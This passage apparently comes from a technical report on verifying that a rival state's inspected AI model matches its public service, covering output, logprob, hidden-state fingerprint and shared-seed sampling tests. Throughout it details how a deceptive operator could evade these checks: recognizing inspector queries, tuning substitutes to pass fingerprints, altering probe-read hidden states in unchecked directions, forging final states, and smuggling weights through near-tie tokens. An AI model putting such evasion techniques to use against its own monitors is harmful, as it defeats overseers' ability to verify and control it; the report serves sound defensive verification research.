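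The MMD test's power stayed below 20% on 8-bit copies of the smaller models and was usually near 5%. Gao and colleagues had found the test effective against 8-bit copies, but Zhu and colleagues' results in the table are closer to Cai's. The test had more power on the larger models at first, but its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, once the substitute wrote only 20% of the answers.

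A government may not care much if the comparison misses an 8-bit copy, but missing a mixture of models matters more, because a state could reserve its concealed model for a few subjects or customers. A rival can also prepare the substitute in advance. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tuned weaker models to pass several output fingerprinting tests in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*.

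### Honest reasons for a mismatch

The same weights can produce noticeably different text in the inspected model and the public API. A public service may put a system prompt (hidden standing instructions) before the user's question. It may sample at a different temperature, exclude unlikely words, or penalize words the answer has already used. It may also store the weights at lower precision.

Even trivial differences can cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on one commercial service, the MMD test flagged it every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

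Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test a composite null hypothesis: that the service runs the claimed model under at least one of many legitimate configurations. They need one public answer per prompt and a copy of the model to score it. At each token, they compute the surprisal s, which is minus the logprob of the chosen token, and subtract H, the surprisal that the model would have on average at that point. With σ² for the variance of the surprisal, the score of the whole answer is

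z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

The three-word model from the previous section gave "Paris" 95%, "Lyon" 4.7% and "cheese" 0.2%. In an answer of 30 tokens, each drawn from those probabilities, "Lyon" should appear once or twice. If it appears six times and "Paris" 24 times, z is about 3.5.

A higher temperature raises z for all the answers, so Mei and colleagues look for the temperature at which the scores sum to about zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest service's settings would cause. An answer written by a different model tends to stay surprising at any temperature, so they count the answers whose z is still above 3. They simulate honest audits under each of 16 to 19 configurations, find the count that only 5% of the audits exceed in each, and use the largest of these counts as the threshold. In the main experiments, the thresholds were between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

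The researchers tested 26 real endpoints that they had classed as honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one processor.

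The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. With short answers, the audit detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on the host, when it wrote 10% of the answers. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the old release wrote a quarter of them. A state could well choose a similarly close substitute for its split serving.

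Allowing for many honest configurations makes a test less sensitive. Mei and colleagues adapted the MMD and rank tests to the same composite null hypothesis, and neither ever detected 10% substitution in 200 requests. But allowing for fewer configurations can produce false accusations. When the set left out the settings that penalize repetition, their own test flagged the Qwen developer's genuine endpoint 27% of the time. Even with the full set, it flagged one service, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

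An inspector can require the rival to declare the public service's system prompt, sampling settings and precision, and to use the same ones on the inspection interface. The test then needs to allow for only one configuration. Without this requirement, the rival can blame almost any mismatch on an undisclosed setting.

Filters are harder to standardize. A public service may refuse a question about cyberattacks before it reaches the model, and this is the kind of question on which the inspector most wants to compare answers.

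### When the public service reports logprobs

Logprobs allow a much more sensitive comparison, if the public service offers them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 per token and Anthropic returned none.

If the inspector can recover enough full lists, it can check whether outputs from the inspected model and the public API lie in the same subspace. Cai and colleagues suggest that monitoring the subspace can reveal fine-tuning and hidden system prompts, but it detects neither if the unembedding matrix stays the same.

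Comparing the logprobs prompt by prompt is a stricter test. In the three-word model, the declared model's final state for some prompt is (2, 1), which gives logprobs of −0.05, −3.05 and −6.05 for "Paris", "Lyon" and "cheese". Suppose the public service runs an edited copy with the same unembedding matrix, and its final state for that prompt is (2, 0.5). Its logits are 3, 1.5 and −2. They still satisfy the relation

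Paris + 2 × Lyon + 3 × cheese = 3 + 3 − 6 = 0,

so the copy passes the subspace check. But its logprobs are −0.21, −1.71 and −5.21, and "Lyon" alone differs by 1.34.

A small edit might change the logprobs by less than the numerical noise in a single request. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) therefore average across requests. They request one token of output each time and test whether the average logprob of each candidate token has changed. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, and they report that it costs a thousandth as much as existing methods.

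The averaging method was designed to follow one service over time. When it is used to compare two channels, averaging removes the random noise but not a constant offset caused by different chips or software. In a controlled test, Cai and colleagues ran the same model on two types of Nvidia processor and with different serving software, and the logprobs differed. The inspector would therefore want both channels to run on the same hardware and software, or would first have to measure the offset that appears when both channels honestly run the same model.

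Logprobs, like hidden states, are comparable only when the preceding text is identical, so the first token after the prompt is the simplest to compare. For later tokens, the inspector can submit the public API's answer to the inspection interface as finished text and compare the resulting logprobs with those from the public API.

Agreement across many varied prompts would be good evidence that the inspected server and the public API run the same model, or at least models with nearly the same outputs. A rival could still defeat the comparison by recognizing the inspector's API requests and using the declared model only for those.

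### Sensitive questions are easier to recognize

An inspector with a limited number of queries wants prompts whose answers change after even a small edit. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sensitivity makes the prompts easier for a provider to recognize.

Their argument starts with a provider who keeps the original model and makes a tampered copy. The provider runs each incoming query through both and labels it a test if the answers differ. Suppose tampering changes the answer to 45% of the test queries and 7% of ordinary ones. The provider then correctly labels 45% of the test queries and 93% of the ordinary ones, an average of 69%. In general, if Δ is the difference between the two rates of change, the best possible detector has an average accuracy of at least

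(1 + Δ)/2.

The inspector can lower this minimum only by making the test queries less sensitive.

Hoque and colleagues studied five published methods for generating sensitive test queries, all for image classifiers that return only a label. The formula alone guaranteed the provider an average detection accuracy of 53–71%, but classifiers trained on the model's outputs and internal features did far better and needed only one pass through the model per query. When the provider knew which method the inspector used, these detectors caught 96–100% of the test queries.

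They then calculated how many queries an inspector would need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers if the provider used the original model to answer every test it recognized. Ordinary images required 221 queries, while the specially made ones required between 2,589 and more than 700,000.

When the provider had trained its detector on the wrong method, 66 special queries could be enough to detect tampering. Hoque and colleagues also designed less conspicuous test images, but tampering changed the answers to these 7.2% of the time, barely more than the 7.1% for ordinary images.

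The inequality also applies to text, but the other numbers may not carry over to language models. The inequality is a reason to use ordinary prompts on the public channel, as the rank test and API-TAIL do. The MMD test's repeated prompts and Chauvin's repeated one-token requests are more conspicuous, so the inspector would have to spread them over many accounts.

Disguising the wording may not be enough, because a state could also use account history and the timing of queries, which the detectors in these experiments did not. It could serve the concealed model only to domestic companies, so a foreign inspector's accounts would always reach the declared model. It could also route queries by subject, and a question about attacking a power grid is recognizable however naturally the inspector phrases it.

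### What a match or mismatch means

If the answers match on ordinary prompts, the rival is probably not serving the public a very different model from the inspected one. If the comparison covers only 200 short text answers, the public API could still be serving an earlier release of the same model or an 8-bit copy. Agreement in logprobs on each prompt makes these possibilities much less likely. Neither test rules out a concealed model used on rare subjects.

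A match also doesn't show that the hidden states are genuine, since a rival can alter the middle-layer states without affecting the text or logprobs. It doesn't rule out a declared decoy either. The inspector would need evidence such as production records to do that.

A mismatch shows that the inspected server and the public API behave differently, but not which of them is running the declared model. If the rival has not declared its public settings, an undisclosed system prompt is a plausible explanation, so the mismatch justifies questions but not an accusation. If both supposedly use the same settings and the mismatch persists with fresh prompts, the most likely remaining explanations are a technical fault, a substituted model or an edited copy. The inspector would need to compare both with a trusted copy of the declared weights to find out which one differs from the declared model.

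## Recomputing the hidden states on a trusted copy

An inspector with a trusted copy of the declared weights can check every hidden state the server returns, including those from the middle layers. The inspector uses the trusted copy to run prefill on the finished text, prompt and answer together, and compares the resulting states with the server's.

Recomputing the hidden states on a trusted copy catches a rival who removed the deception direction from the layer-15 state. The trusted copy's own layer-15 state still contains that direction, so the two vectors differ by the part the rival removed.

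For Llama 3.1 8B, one state takes up 8,192 bytes in bfloat16, so the states from all 32 layers take up about 262 kilobytes per token. A million tokens would fill 262 gigabytes, which a government can easily store. Companies handle far more text, so the published methods compress each state into a short fingerprint. An inspector who receives full states doesn't need the compression, but the fingerprint experiments are still the best evidence of how well an inspector can tell genuine states from false ones. A wary rival might also agree to release a fingerprint but not a full state.

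### TOPLOC: comparing the largest values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fingerprint for customers of companies that run open-weight models to use. It relies on how computers round numbers. Bfloat16 stores a number as an exponent, which gives a power of two, and a mantissa from 0 to 127, which gives the position between that power and the next. For example, 5.25 is 4 × (1 + 40/128), so its exponent is 2 and its mantissa is 40.

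Rounding affects the small entries of a hidden state most, because many of them result from large numbers nearly canceling. Ong and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, recomputed the hidden states, and compared them with the originals at the 2,048th token. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest entries but for only 91.5% of all 4,096. TOPLOC therefore uses only the 128 largest.

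The server makes one fingerprint for every 32 new tokens:

1. It finds the 128 entries of the last hidden state with the largest magnitudes.
2. It treats each entry's position and value as a point on a graph and finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 points.
3. It sends the polynomial's 128 coefficients.

With only two entries, the polynomial is a straight line. If position 3 holds the value 20 and position 7 holds 28, the line is y = 14 + 2x, and the server sends 14 and 2. An inspector whose largest entries are also at positions 3 and 7 puts those positions into the formula and gets back 20 and 28. If the inspector's largest entries are at positions 3 and 8, the formula gives 30 for position 8, a number unrelated to the server's state. The real method uses whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a chosen modulus, which keeps the coefficients exact. Because the server doesn't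 send the positions, each entry takes two bytes instead of six. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about eight per token.

The inspector recomputes the state, evaluates the polynomial at the positions of its own 128 largest entries, and compares the results with those entries. Where the exponents match, it also records the difference between the mantissas. For bfloat16, it rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 exponents mismatch, or if the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 or a median above 8. Even an honest server will produce some exponent mismatches, because neighbouring numbers such as 3.984 and 4 can have different exponents.

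Ong and colleagues measured how much hidden states vary between honest runs by generating 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts and varying the chips and the attention code. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and INTELLECT-1, and added Llama 3.1 70B when they tested substitution.

| Difference between server and inspector | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 or 4090 chips, same model | at most 20 |
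| Attention code, same model | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, with every honest fingerprint passing and every dishonest one failing. However, they chose the thresholds after analysing errors from these same experiments, so the absence of false alarms partly reflects that choice.

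Because the gap in the table is wide, an inspector should be able to detect crude falsification. A substituted model fails by a large margin, and so should states that the rival invented or replayed from another prompt, since even a short hidden instruction changes most of the exponents.

### Activation-DiFR: comparing random projections

Karvonen and colleagues compress the state differently. The server and the inspector use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P, which has k rows of length one, all at right angles to each other. From its hidden state h, the server sends the k numbers

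f = P h.

The inspector applies P to its own state ĥ and measures the distance ‖P h − P ĥ‖. A random projection roughly preserves the relative distances between vectors. On average, it multiplies the squared distance by k/D, where k is the number of rows in P and D is the number of entries in the state. With 32 rows and 4,096 entries, that factor is 1/128.

Suppose a state has four numbers and P has the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If the trusted copy computes the state (4, 2, 1, 1), the fingerprint is (4, 1).

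| State on the server | Fingerprint | Distance from (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with rounding: (4.02, 2, 1, 0.98) | (4, 1.02) | 0.02 |
| From an edited copy: (3, 2, 1, 1) | (3.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| Altered on purpose: (4, 1, 1, 2) | (4, 1) | 0 |

As the last row shows, a rival who knows P can alter the state in any direction that P maps to zero. P has 32 rows and the state has 4,096 entries, so there are 4,064 independent directions of this kind. An inspector who uses fingerprints to check full states should therefore draw the seed only after the server has sent the states.

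Karvonen and colleagues tested the method by running 2,000 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, collecting about a million tokens from each setup. The honest setups used Nvidia H200 or A100 chips, singly or in groups of four, and two serving programs. The faulty ones included a model with 4-bit weights and a model with an 8-bit KV cache (its working memory of earlier tokens). The researchers recomputed all the texts by prefill, averaged the scores over batches of tokens, and trained a classifier on half the data to separate faulty batches from honest ones.

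They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stricter version counts only performance at false-alarm rates below 1%. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
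| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Their headline figure of two tokens for 4-bit weights refers to the ordinary AUC. With false alarms below 1%, it takes four.

The strict figures are the better guide for an inspector. When the only fault was a wrong random seed, the ordinary AUC for a single token was 0.85, even though the seed affects only which word the software picks, not how the model processes a given text. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a classifier can exploit small, consistent differences between hardware setups. The strict figure was 0.51, correctly close to chance.

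### TOPLOC's perfect score

Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. Ong and colleagues reported 100% accuracy in the original TOPLOC paper, but the two findings are compatible because Ong's team tested larger changes. They swapped whole models, added hidden instructions, and compared 32-bit with 16-bit arithmetic, but did not try 4-bit weights. In preliminary runs they could tell 8-bit from 16-bit inference, though by a small margin that might hold only if both sides used the same chips and attention code.

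TOPLOC's 128 values contain enough information to detect quantization. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the fixed thresholds with a classifier trained on each model's averaged TOPLOC scores, and it detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens. The original threshold of 38 mismatches has to be high enough for the noisiest honest setup of any model to pass, so a quantized copy of a less noisy model can pass too.

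Their own method reached the same accuracy with less data. The next table gives the bytes per token needed for a strict AUC of 0.999 against the 8-bit cache. The averages can be below one byte because the server fingerprints only some of the tokens.

| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
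| Qwen3-30B-A3B, server on A100 and inspector on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

Neither study tried to detect a fine-tuned copy from its hidden states, which is the case a government would care about most. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a different model. A copy trained to fail at planning cyberattacks might have nearly normal hidden states when asked for a recipe. Its states probably differ more when it is asked about cyberattacks, because its answer has to change. This is another reason to check sensitive subjects.

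If an inspector fingerprints only one layer, the rival can still change what it reports for the others. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) checks selected layers throughout the model. An inspector with full states and a trusted copy can compare every layer that its probes read.

The inspector can also compare the probe readings themselves. Suppose honest noise moves a state by a total distance of 1, spread evenly over 4,096 directions. The noise along any one direction is then about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If the rival shifts the state by 0.5 along the deception direction, the total distance rises only to

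√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12,

which the inspector might well accept. Along the deception direction, however, the shift is 32 times the usual noise. Real noise is not spread so evenly, and the advantage could be smaller in practice, but comparing the readings costs almost nothing.

### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, the inspector needs to know how far honest runs stray from the trusted copy. The inspector can run the declared weights on every permitted combination of chips and software, score the results, and choose a threshold that only 1% of honest batches exceed. The inspector has to control these calibration runs, or at least watch them closely, because a rival that supplied them could add noise to raise the threshold.

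Each additional setup that the agreement permits tends to widen the range of honest scores. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. When that model's server ran on A100s and the inspector used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 26 times as much data per token as when both used H200s. In their main calibration for this model, Karvonen and colleagues also left out the honest setup that looked like an 8-bit cache. An agreement would have to settle in advance which programs count as honest.

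A few very large errors can dominate the inspector's average score for a batch. Karvonen and colleagues limit this by capping extreme scores, and in some cases a well-chosen cap cut the number of tokens they needed by more than a factor of five.

They also suggest a simpler form of calibration for companies. The verifier deliberately degrades one reference copy, for instance with an 8-bit cache, and treats deviations up to the size this causes as harmless. This would work poorly between rival states, because the rival would know how large an edit it could hide.

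Even a well-calibrated threshold produces false alarms if the inspector checks often enough. At a rate of 1% per check, the 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred independent checks comes from

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

To bring this down to 1%, the inspector needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 per check. Estimating a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest batches. A million tokens would make 62,500 batches of 16, and about six of those should exceed the threshold, so a calibration the size of Karvonen's would give only a rough estimate.

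The inspector could instead require a second failure on a fresh prompt before raising an alarm. If an honest server has a 1% chance of failing each check, and the failures are independent, it will fail both one time in 10,000. But the failures may not be independent, because an honest server that runs on a chip type missing from the calibration could fail every time.

Ong and colleagues warn that a customer could make an honest server fail by searching for prompts that make rounding errors grow unusually large. A hostile inspector could use the same method to fabricate a violation. The rival would want the right to rerun any disputed text on several honest setups to show whether it gives unstable results.

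*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes a sequence of responses to ambiguous findings. The inspector first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious area more intensively, and only then demands more intrusive access or, in extreme cases, asks the other state to pause its computing clusters. For a disputed hidden state, the first two steps take little effort because both sides can recompute it from the same text.

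### If honest runs matched exactly

The threshold could be zero if honest runs always produced identical bits. Much of the work towards this is on kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published a set of these kernels in September 2025. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, with an overhead of about 61.5%, which the SGLang team later cut to about 34%. Individual operations can slow down much more. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant versions of normalization and two other common operations took 2.1 to 5.6 times as long, and that the overhead for matrix multiplication reached a factor of 36. *LLM-42* (2026) tries to avoid most of this overhead by generating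 text in the ordinary way, checking it afterwards, and going back wherever the check finds a mismatch. For an inspection of a few million tokens, even the higher overheads would add little computation.

The inspector computes by prefill what the server computed token by token, so the kernels must give the same bits both ways, in addition to being batch-invariant. *Vosti* (2026) sets out conditions that guarantee these matching bits within one fixed deployment, including when the server splits up a long text or reuses stored results.

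If the two sides use different types of chip, the kernels also have to give the same results on both. Cooper and colleagues point out that the Thinking Machines kernels do not. Their own kernels, ReproFuse, do all their arithmetic with a standardized multiply-and-add operation that rounds the same way on every chip that follows the standard.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) leaves the server's fast software unchanged. Cankaya finds that common serving programs are already deterministic if the verifier has the right information about the original run and the software avoids atomic functions, which can let the order of additions vary between runs. The verifier can then repeat the run exactly. He also emulates several types of Nvidia chip in software, so the verifier doesn't need the same hardware. The verifier can then use the rounding errors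 as a signature of the chips and software that the server used.

Baker and colleagues suggest converting the model's weights and intermediate values to integers, which add up to the same total in any order. For mixture-of-experts models, the verifier would also have to replay whole batches. The integer model would differ from the original, so the rival would have to declare and use the integer version.

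With exact matching, a 4-bit or lightly fine-tuned copy of the model would fail on almost any text. An honest server would fail only because of a software fault, a mistake in the records of the run, or a hardware error. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours, so recomputing a mismatch should show whether such an error caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues agree that verification becomes simple when both sides use the same model, software and chips, but they expect commercial services to keep needing statistical tests because their setups vary. Two governments can specify a single inspection server's setup in their agreement, so exact matching is more realistic for them than for commercial services, if the inspector can find somewhere to run the copy.

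### Where to keep the copy

If the declared model is secret, both sides need a place where the inspector can compute with the weights but not take them away.

Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides guard. The inspector supplies, physically secures and operates the chips, which gives it confidence in the results. The inspected state controls everything that leaves the room. It blocks outside connections, perhaps with a metal enclosure that stops radio waves. It also supervises the operators and checks that nobody carries out a storage device. Someone could still bribe a guard, but the state already runs that risk in its own data centers. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as a remaining challenge.

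Very little information has to leave the cluster. The inspector could bring in the hidden states that the server returned, recompute them inside, and take out only a "pass" or "fail" for each text. Ten thousand results would come to 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, while the weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 16 gigabytes. If a text fails, the inspector will want to know which layer differed and by how much, but that takes only a few more bytes.

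The two sides could also put the chips inside the rival's own facility. Each would then have to confirm that the other had not tampered with them. Baker and colleagues think scanning the devices and disclosing their designs would be harder for such processors than for simple sensors.

Numerical noise is lowest when the inspector uses the same type of chip as the rival, but if the rival's country makes that chip, it may contain a hidden function that falsifies the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rival convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware, or that the inspector emulate the rival's chips. One expert they interviewed estimated that emulation would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself, and thought it practical only at very small scales. At that rate, emulating 1,000 tokens would cost about as much as running ten million normally, or tens of dollars.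 Activation-DiFR needed only four tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

Cooper et al. and Cankaya demonstrated exact matching only between different Nvidia chips. If a Chinese server ran on Huawei processors and the inspector's cluster on Nvidia ones, the inspector might have to go back to a statistical threshold and calibrate it for that pair of chips.

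## Checking that the text was sampled from the reported states

Even if every hidden state matches the trusted copy, a different model may have generated the text. The rival can generate an answer with a concealed model, then use prefill to run the declared model over it and obtain matching states. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call fingerprints of internal states a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity".

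Suppose the declared model would give a working plan when asked how to disable a power grid. The rival has a concealed model write a refusal, then runs the declared model on that text. The inspector receives the refusal and the declared model's genuine states from reading it. The states for the question are unaffected, but the inspector can learn little from the states for the answer about what the declared model would have written.

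The inspector therefore has to check that the declared model would have chosen each word. Ordinary sampling makes this hard, because the rival can attribute any reasonably likely word to chance. Sharing the random seed rules out most such explanations, because the inspector can repeat the same random draws.

### Gumbel-max sampling with a shared seed

The serving software first discards unlikely words. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, it kept at most the 50 likeliest words, and of those only enough to cover 95% of the probability. It then draws a random number gᵢ for each remaining word i and picks the word with the largest

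ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the word's logit and T is the temperature. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution. To draw one, the software takes a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and computes

g = −log(−log u).

With this distribution, each word wins with exactly the probability the model gives it. In the three-word model, "Paris" has a logit of 4 and "Lyon" has a logit of 1, so at a temperature of 1, "Lyon" beats "Paris" only if its random number is more than 3 higher. The difference between two Gumbel numbers exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + eˣ), which is about 4.7% for x = 3.

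The random numbers used to choose each word come from a seed and a fixed formula, so anyone who knows both can reproduce them. Once the server and the inspector share a seed, the logits alone determine the next word. One seed can cover a whole answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes samplers that get the randomness for each position by hashing the seed together with the position.

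Some software, including Hugging Face's, draws a single number u for each position instead. It lays the words' probabilities end to end and picks the word whose stretch contains u. In the three-word model, "Paris" covers 0 to 0.95 and "Lyon" covers 0.95 to about 0.998, so u = 0.97 gives "Lyon". The same seed can give different words under the two methods, so the agreement has to specify the sampling code. It should also say whether the server may use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts words for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to check one version of speculative decoding, but the server would have to record how it chose each word, and they have not tested the check.

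### The Token-DiFR score

Karvonen and colleagues' test, Token-DiFR, needs a trusted copy and the seed. The inspector runs the finished text through the copy by prefill, regenerates the noise, and finds the word t̂ that the copy would have picked at each position. If the server's word is t\*, the score is

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t\*] + T g[t\*]).

The score is zero if the server and the copy produce the same word. Otherwise, it is the margin by which the server's word fell short of the copy's. The copy always receives the server's own preceding words as input, so one mismatch doesn't distort later comparisons.

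Here is one position in the three-word model, with invented noise and a temperature of 1:

| Word | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the server sent this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | −0.9 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Lyon | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| cheese | −2 | 0.3 | −1.7 | 5.2 |

With this seed, the server should have sent "Lyon". A test based on probabilities alone would not flag "Paris", which has a 95% chance of appearing, but Token-DiFR gives it a score of 0.4. If the noise for "Paris" had been −0.51, the totals would have been 3.49 and 3.5, and rounding could have led an honest server to send "Paris". Its score would then have been only 0.01.

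A token that the copy's filters discarded gets an infinite score, which the inspector replaces with a fixed maximum. The inspector then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold calibrated on honest runs.

### How many tokens the test needs

In the honest Llama 3.1 8B runs, the server's token matched the copy's about 99% of the time. The match rate was 97% with an 8-bit cache or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and 92% with 4-bit weights. Even with the wrong seed, 76% of tokens matched, because at many positions one token is so likely that the sampling noise rarely changes the choice. A matching token is weak evidence of which model is running, so this test needs far more tokens than comparing hidden states.

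The next table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest servers on both H200 and A100 chips. The values are again strict AUCs, where 0.5 is roughly chance.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
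| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

According to the paper's summary, 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights; this figure is based on the ordinary AUC. Activation-DiFR needed only four tokens by the strict measure.

The mixture of chips explains the failure to detect the changed temperature. When the server and the inspector both used H200s, Token-DiFR detected the change within a few thousand tokens. The inspector's copy picked the same token as an honest H200 server about 99.9% of the time, but agreement fell to 97% with an honest A100 server, close to the 96% for a server with an 8-bit cache. Agreement with the honest Hugging Face setup was only about 95%. The two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, showed almost no such loss. Karvonen and colleagues are not sure whether the larger model's mixture-of-experts design or the serving software caused it.

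Without a seed, the inspector could measure the text's average surprisal under the declared model. This detected the higher temperature on mixed chips. But when Karvonen and colleagues lowered the 4-bit model's temperature until its average surprisal matched the honest model's, detection fell to near chance. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

### A single falsified answer

An average over thousands of tokens won't expose a rival that falsifies only a few answers. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault by replacing 1% of the tokens with a random choice between the top two. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed chips, the ordinary average missed it. When they counted only the most extreme scores, roughly the top one in 10,000, they detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

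The experiments did not include text written by a different model or a fine-tuned copy. The wrong-seed runs are the closest stand-in for a concealed model that ignores the seed. In those runs, a tenth of Llama's tokens scored above 2.16. In honest runs, fewer than one token in a thousand either scored above 2 or was a word that the filters had discarded. A 100-token answer written without regard to the seed should therefore contain about ten tokens that score above 2.16, and an honest answer usually none. For Llama at least, one 100-token answer could be enough to tell the two apart.

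A careful rival would give the concealed model the same seed. If the two models are similar, they will pick the same token at most positions, as the 4-bit copy did. Only about 1% of that copy's tokens fell outside the filters. A fine-tuned model would probably stand out more on the subject it was trained to conceal, because its answers there have to differ from the reported model's.

### How much freedom the seed leaves

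An answer that scores close to zero throughout is, apart from near ties, the answer the declared model would have given to that prompt with that seed, so it hardly matters which model wrote it.

Rinberg and colleagues measure how much freedom the near ties give a server to choose its output. They consider a hacked server that smuggles out a company's model weights inside ordinary answers. If the checker only counts mismatches, each one it allows could be any token in the vocabulary, which for Llama's 128,256 tokens can carry up to 17 bits. They instead estimate how likely an honest run with the same seed would be to produce each token, given normal numerical noise, and flag the unlikely ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this slowed the smuggling by a factor of at least 200, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

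A rival who only wants to avoid an embarrassing answer needs much less freedom. Suppose a 500-token answer contains ten near ties, each between two acceptable words. The text can continue differently after each one, so the rival can choose from about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers. If the declared model gives a dangerous answer half the time, some of those will almost certainly be harmless. Over many inspections, the rival would output the losing word in a near tie more often than an honest server would, and the average score might reveal this.

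Deterministic software would remove the freedom altogether. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 test runs across two separate machines with H100 chips. Between A100 and H100 chips, the logits differed by about one part in ten million, which could still change the result when two tokens are nearly tied.

### Using the server's own final states

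An inspector who holds only the unembedding matrix W and the scaling factors g can apply the same score to the server's final states. They compute the logits from each reported state, add the noise from the shared seed, and check whether the server's word has the highest total. If the server is honest, only rounding in this last step can cause a mismatch, so mismatches should be very rare.

Reported logprobs would work as well as logits, because the two differ by a constant that cancels out of δ. If the filter keeps 50 words, the inspector needs only the top 50 logprobs at each position.

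This check catches a rival who runs the declared model over a concealed model's text and returns the true final states. Suppose the concealed model wrote "Paris" at the position in the table. The declared model's state there is (2, 1), which gives "Lyon" with that noise, so the text doesn't match the state.

The rival can fix this by altering the state. If it sends (2, 1.2), the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" become 4.4 and 0.8. Adding the noise gives 3.5 and 3.3, so "Paris" wins and the score is zero. An edited copy of the model that keeps the original W needs no forged states, because its real states already match its text.

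The check therefore tests whether the text matches the reported final states, but not whether the declared weights produced those states or whether the reported middle-layer states are correct. An inspector with a trusted copy can test both by recomputing the states, since the copy would compute (2, 1) where the server reported (2, 1.2).

*IMMACULATE* (2026) similarly separates the two questions. The server commits to the logits it used for each choice. A cryptographic proof then shows that each choice follows from those logits, and also shows how far the logits are from those of the declared full-precision model. Numerical noise affects only this distance, so the check on the choices can be exact.

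A shared seed could also make the comparison with the rival's public service more precise. The inspector would send the same prompt and seed to both channels, then score the public answer using logprobs from the inspection interface. If both channels run the declared model, nearly every word should score zero. This works only if the public service accepts a seed and uses a known sampling method. An unusual seed setting might also reveal that the account belongs to the inspector.

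### VeriLLM's check of tokens against states

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which strangers run parts of a large model for payment and others check their work. Each verifier recomputes the states for its own group of layers. The verifier for the last group also computes the logits from the final state it recomputed and checks that the word with the highest logit is the one the network reported.

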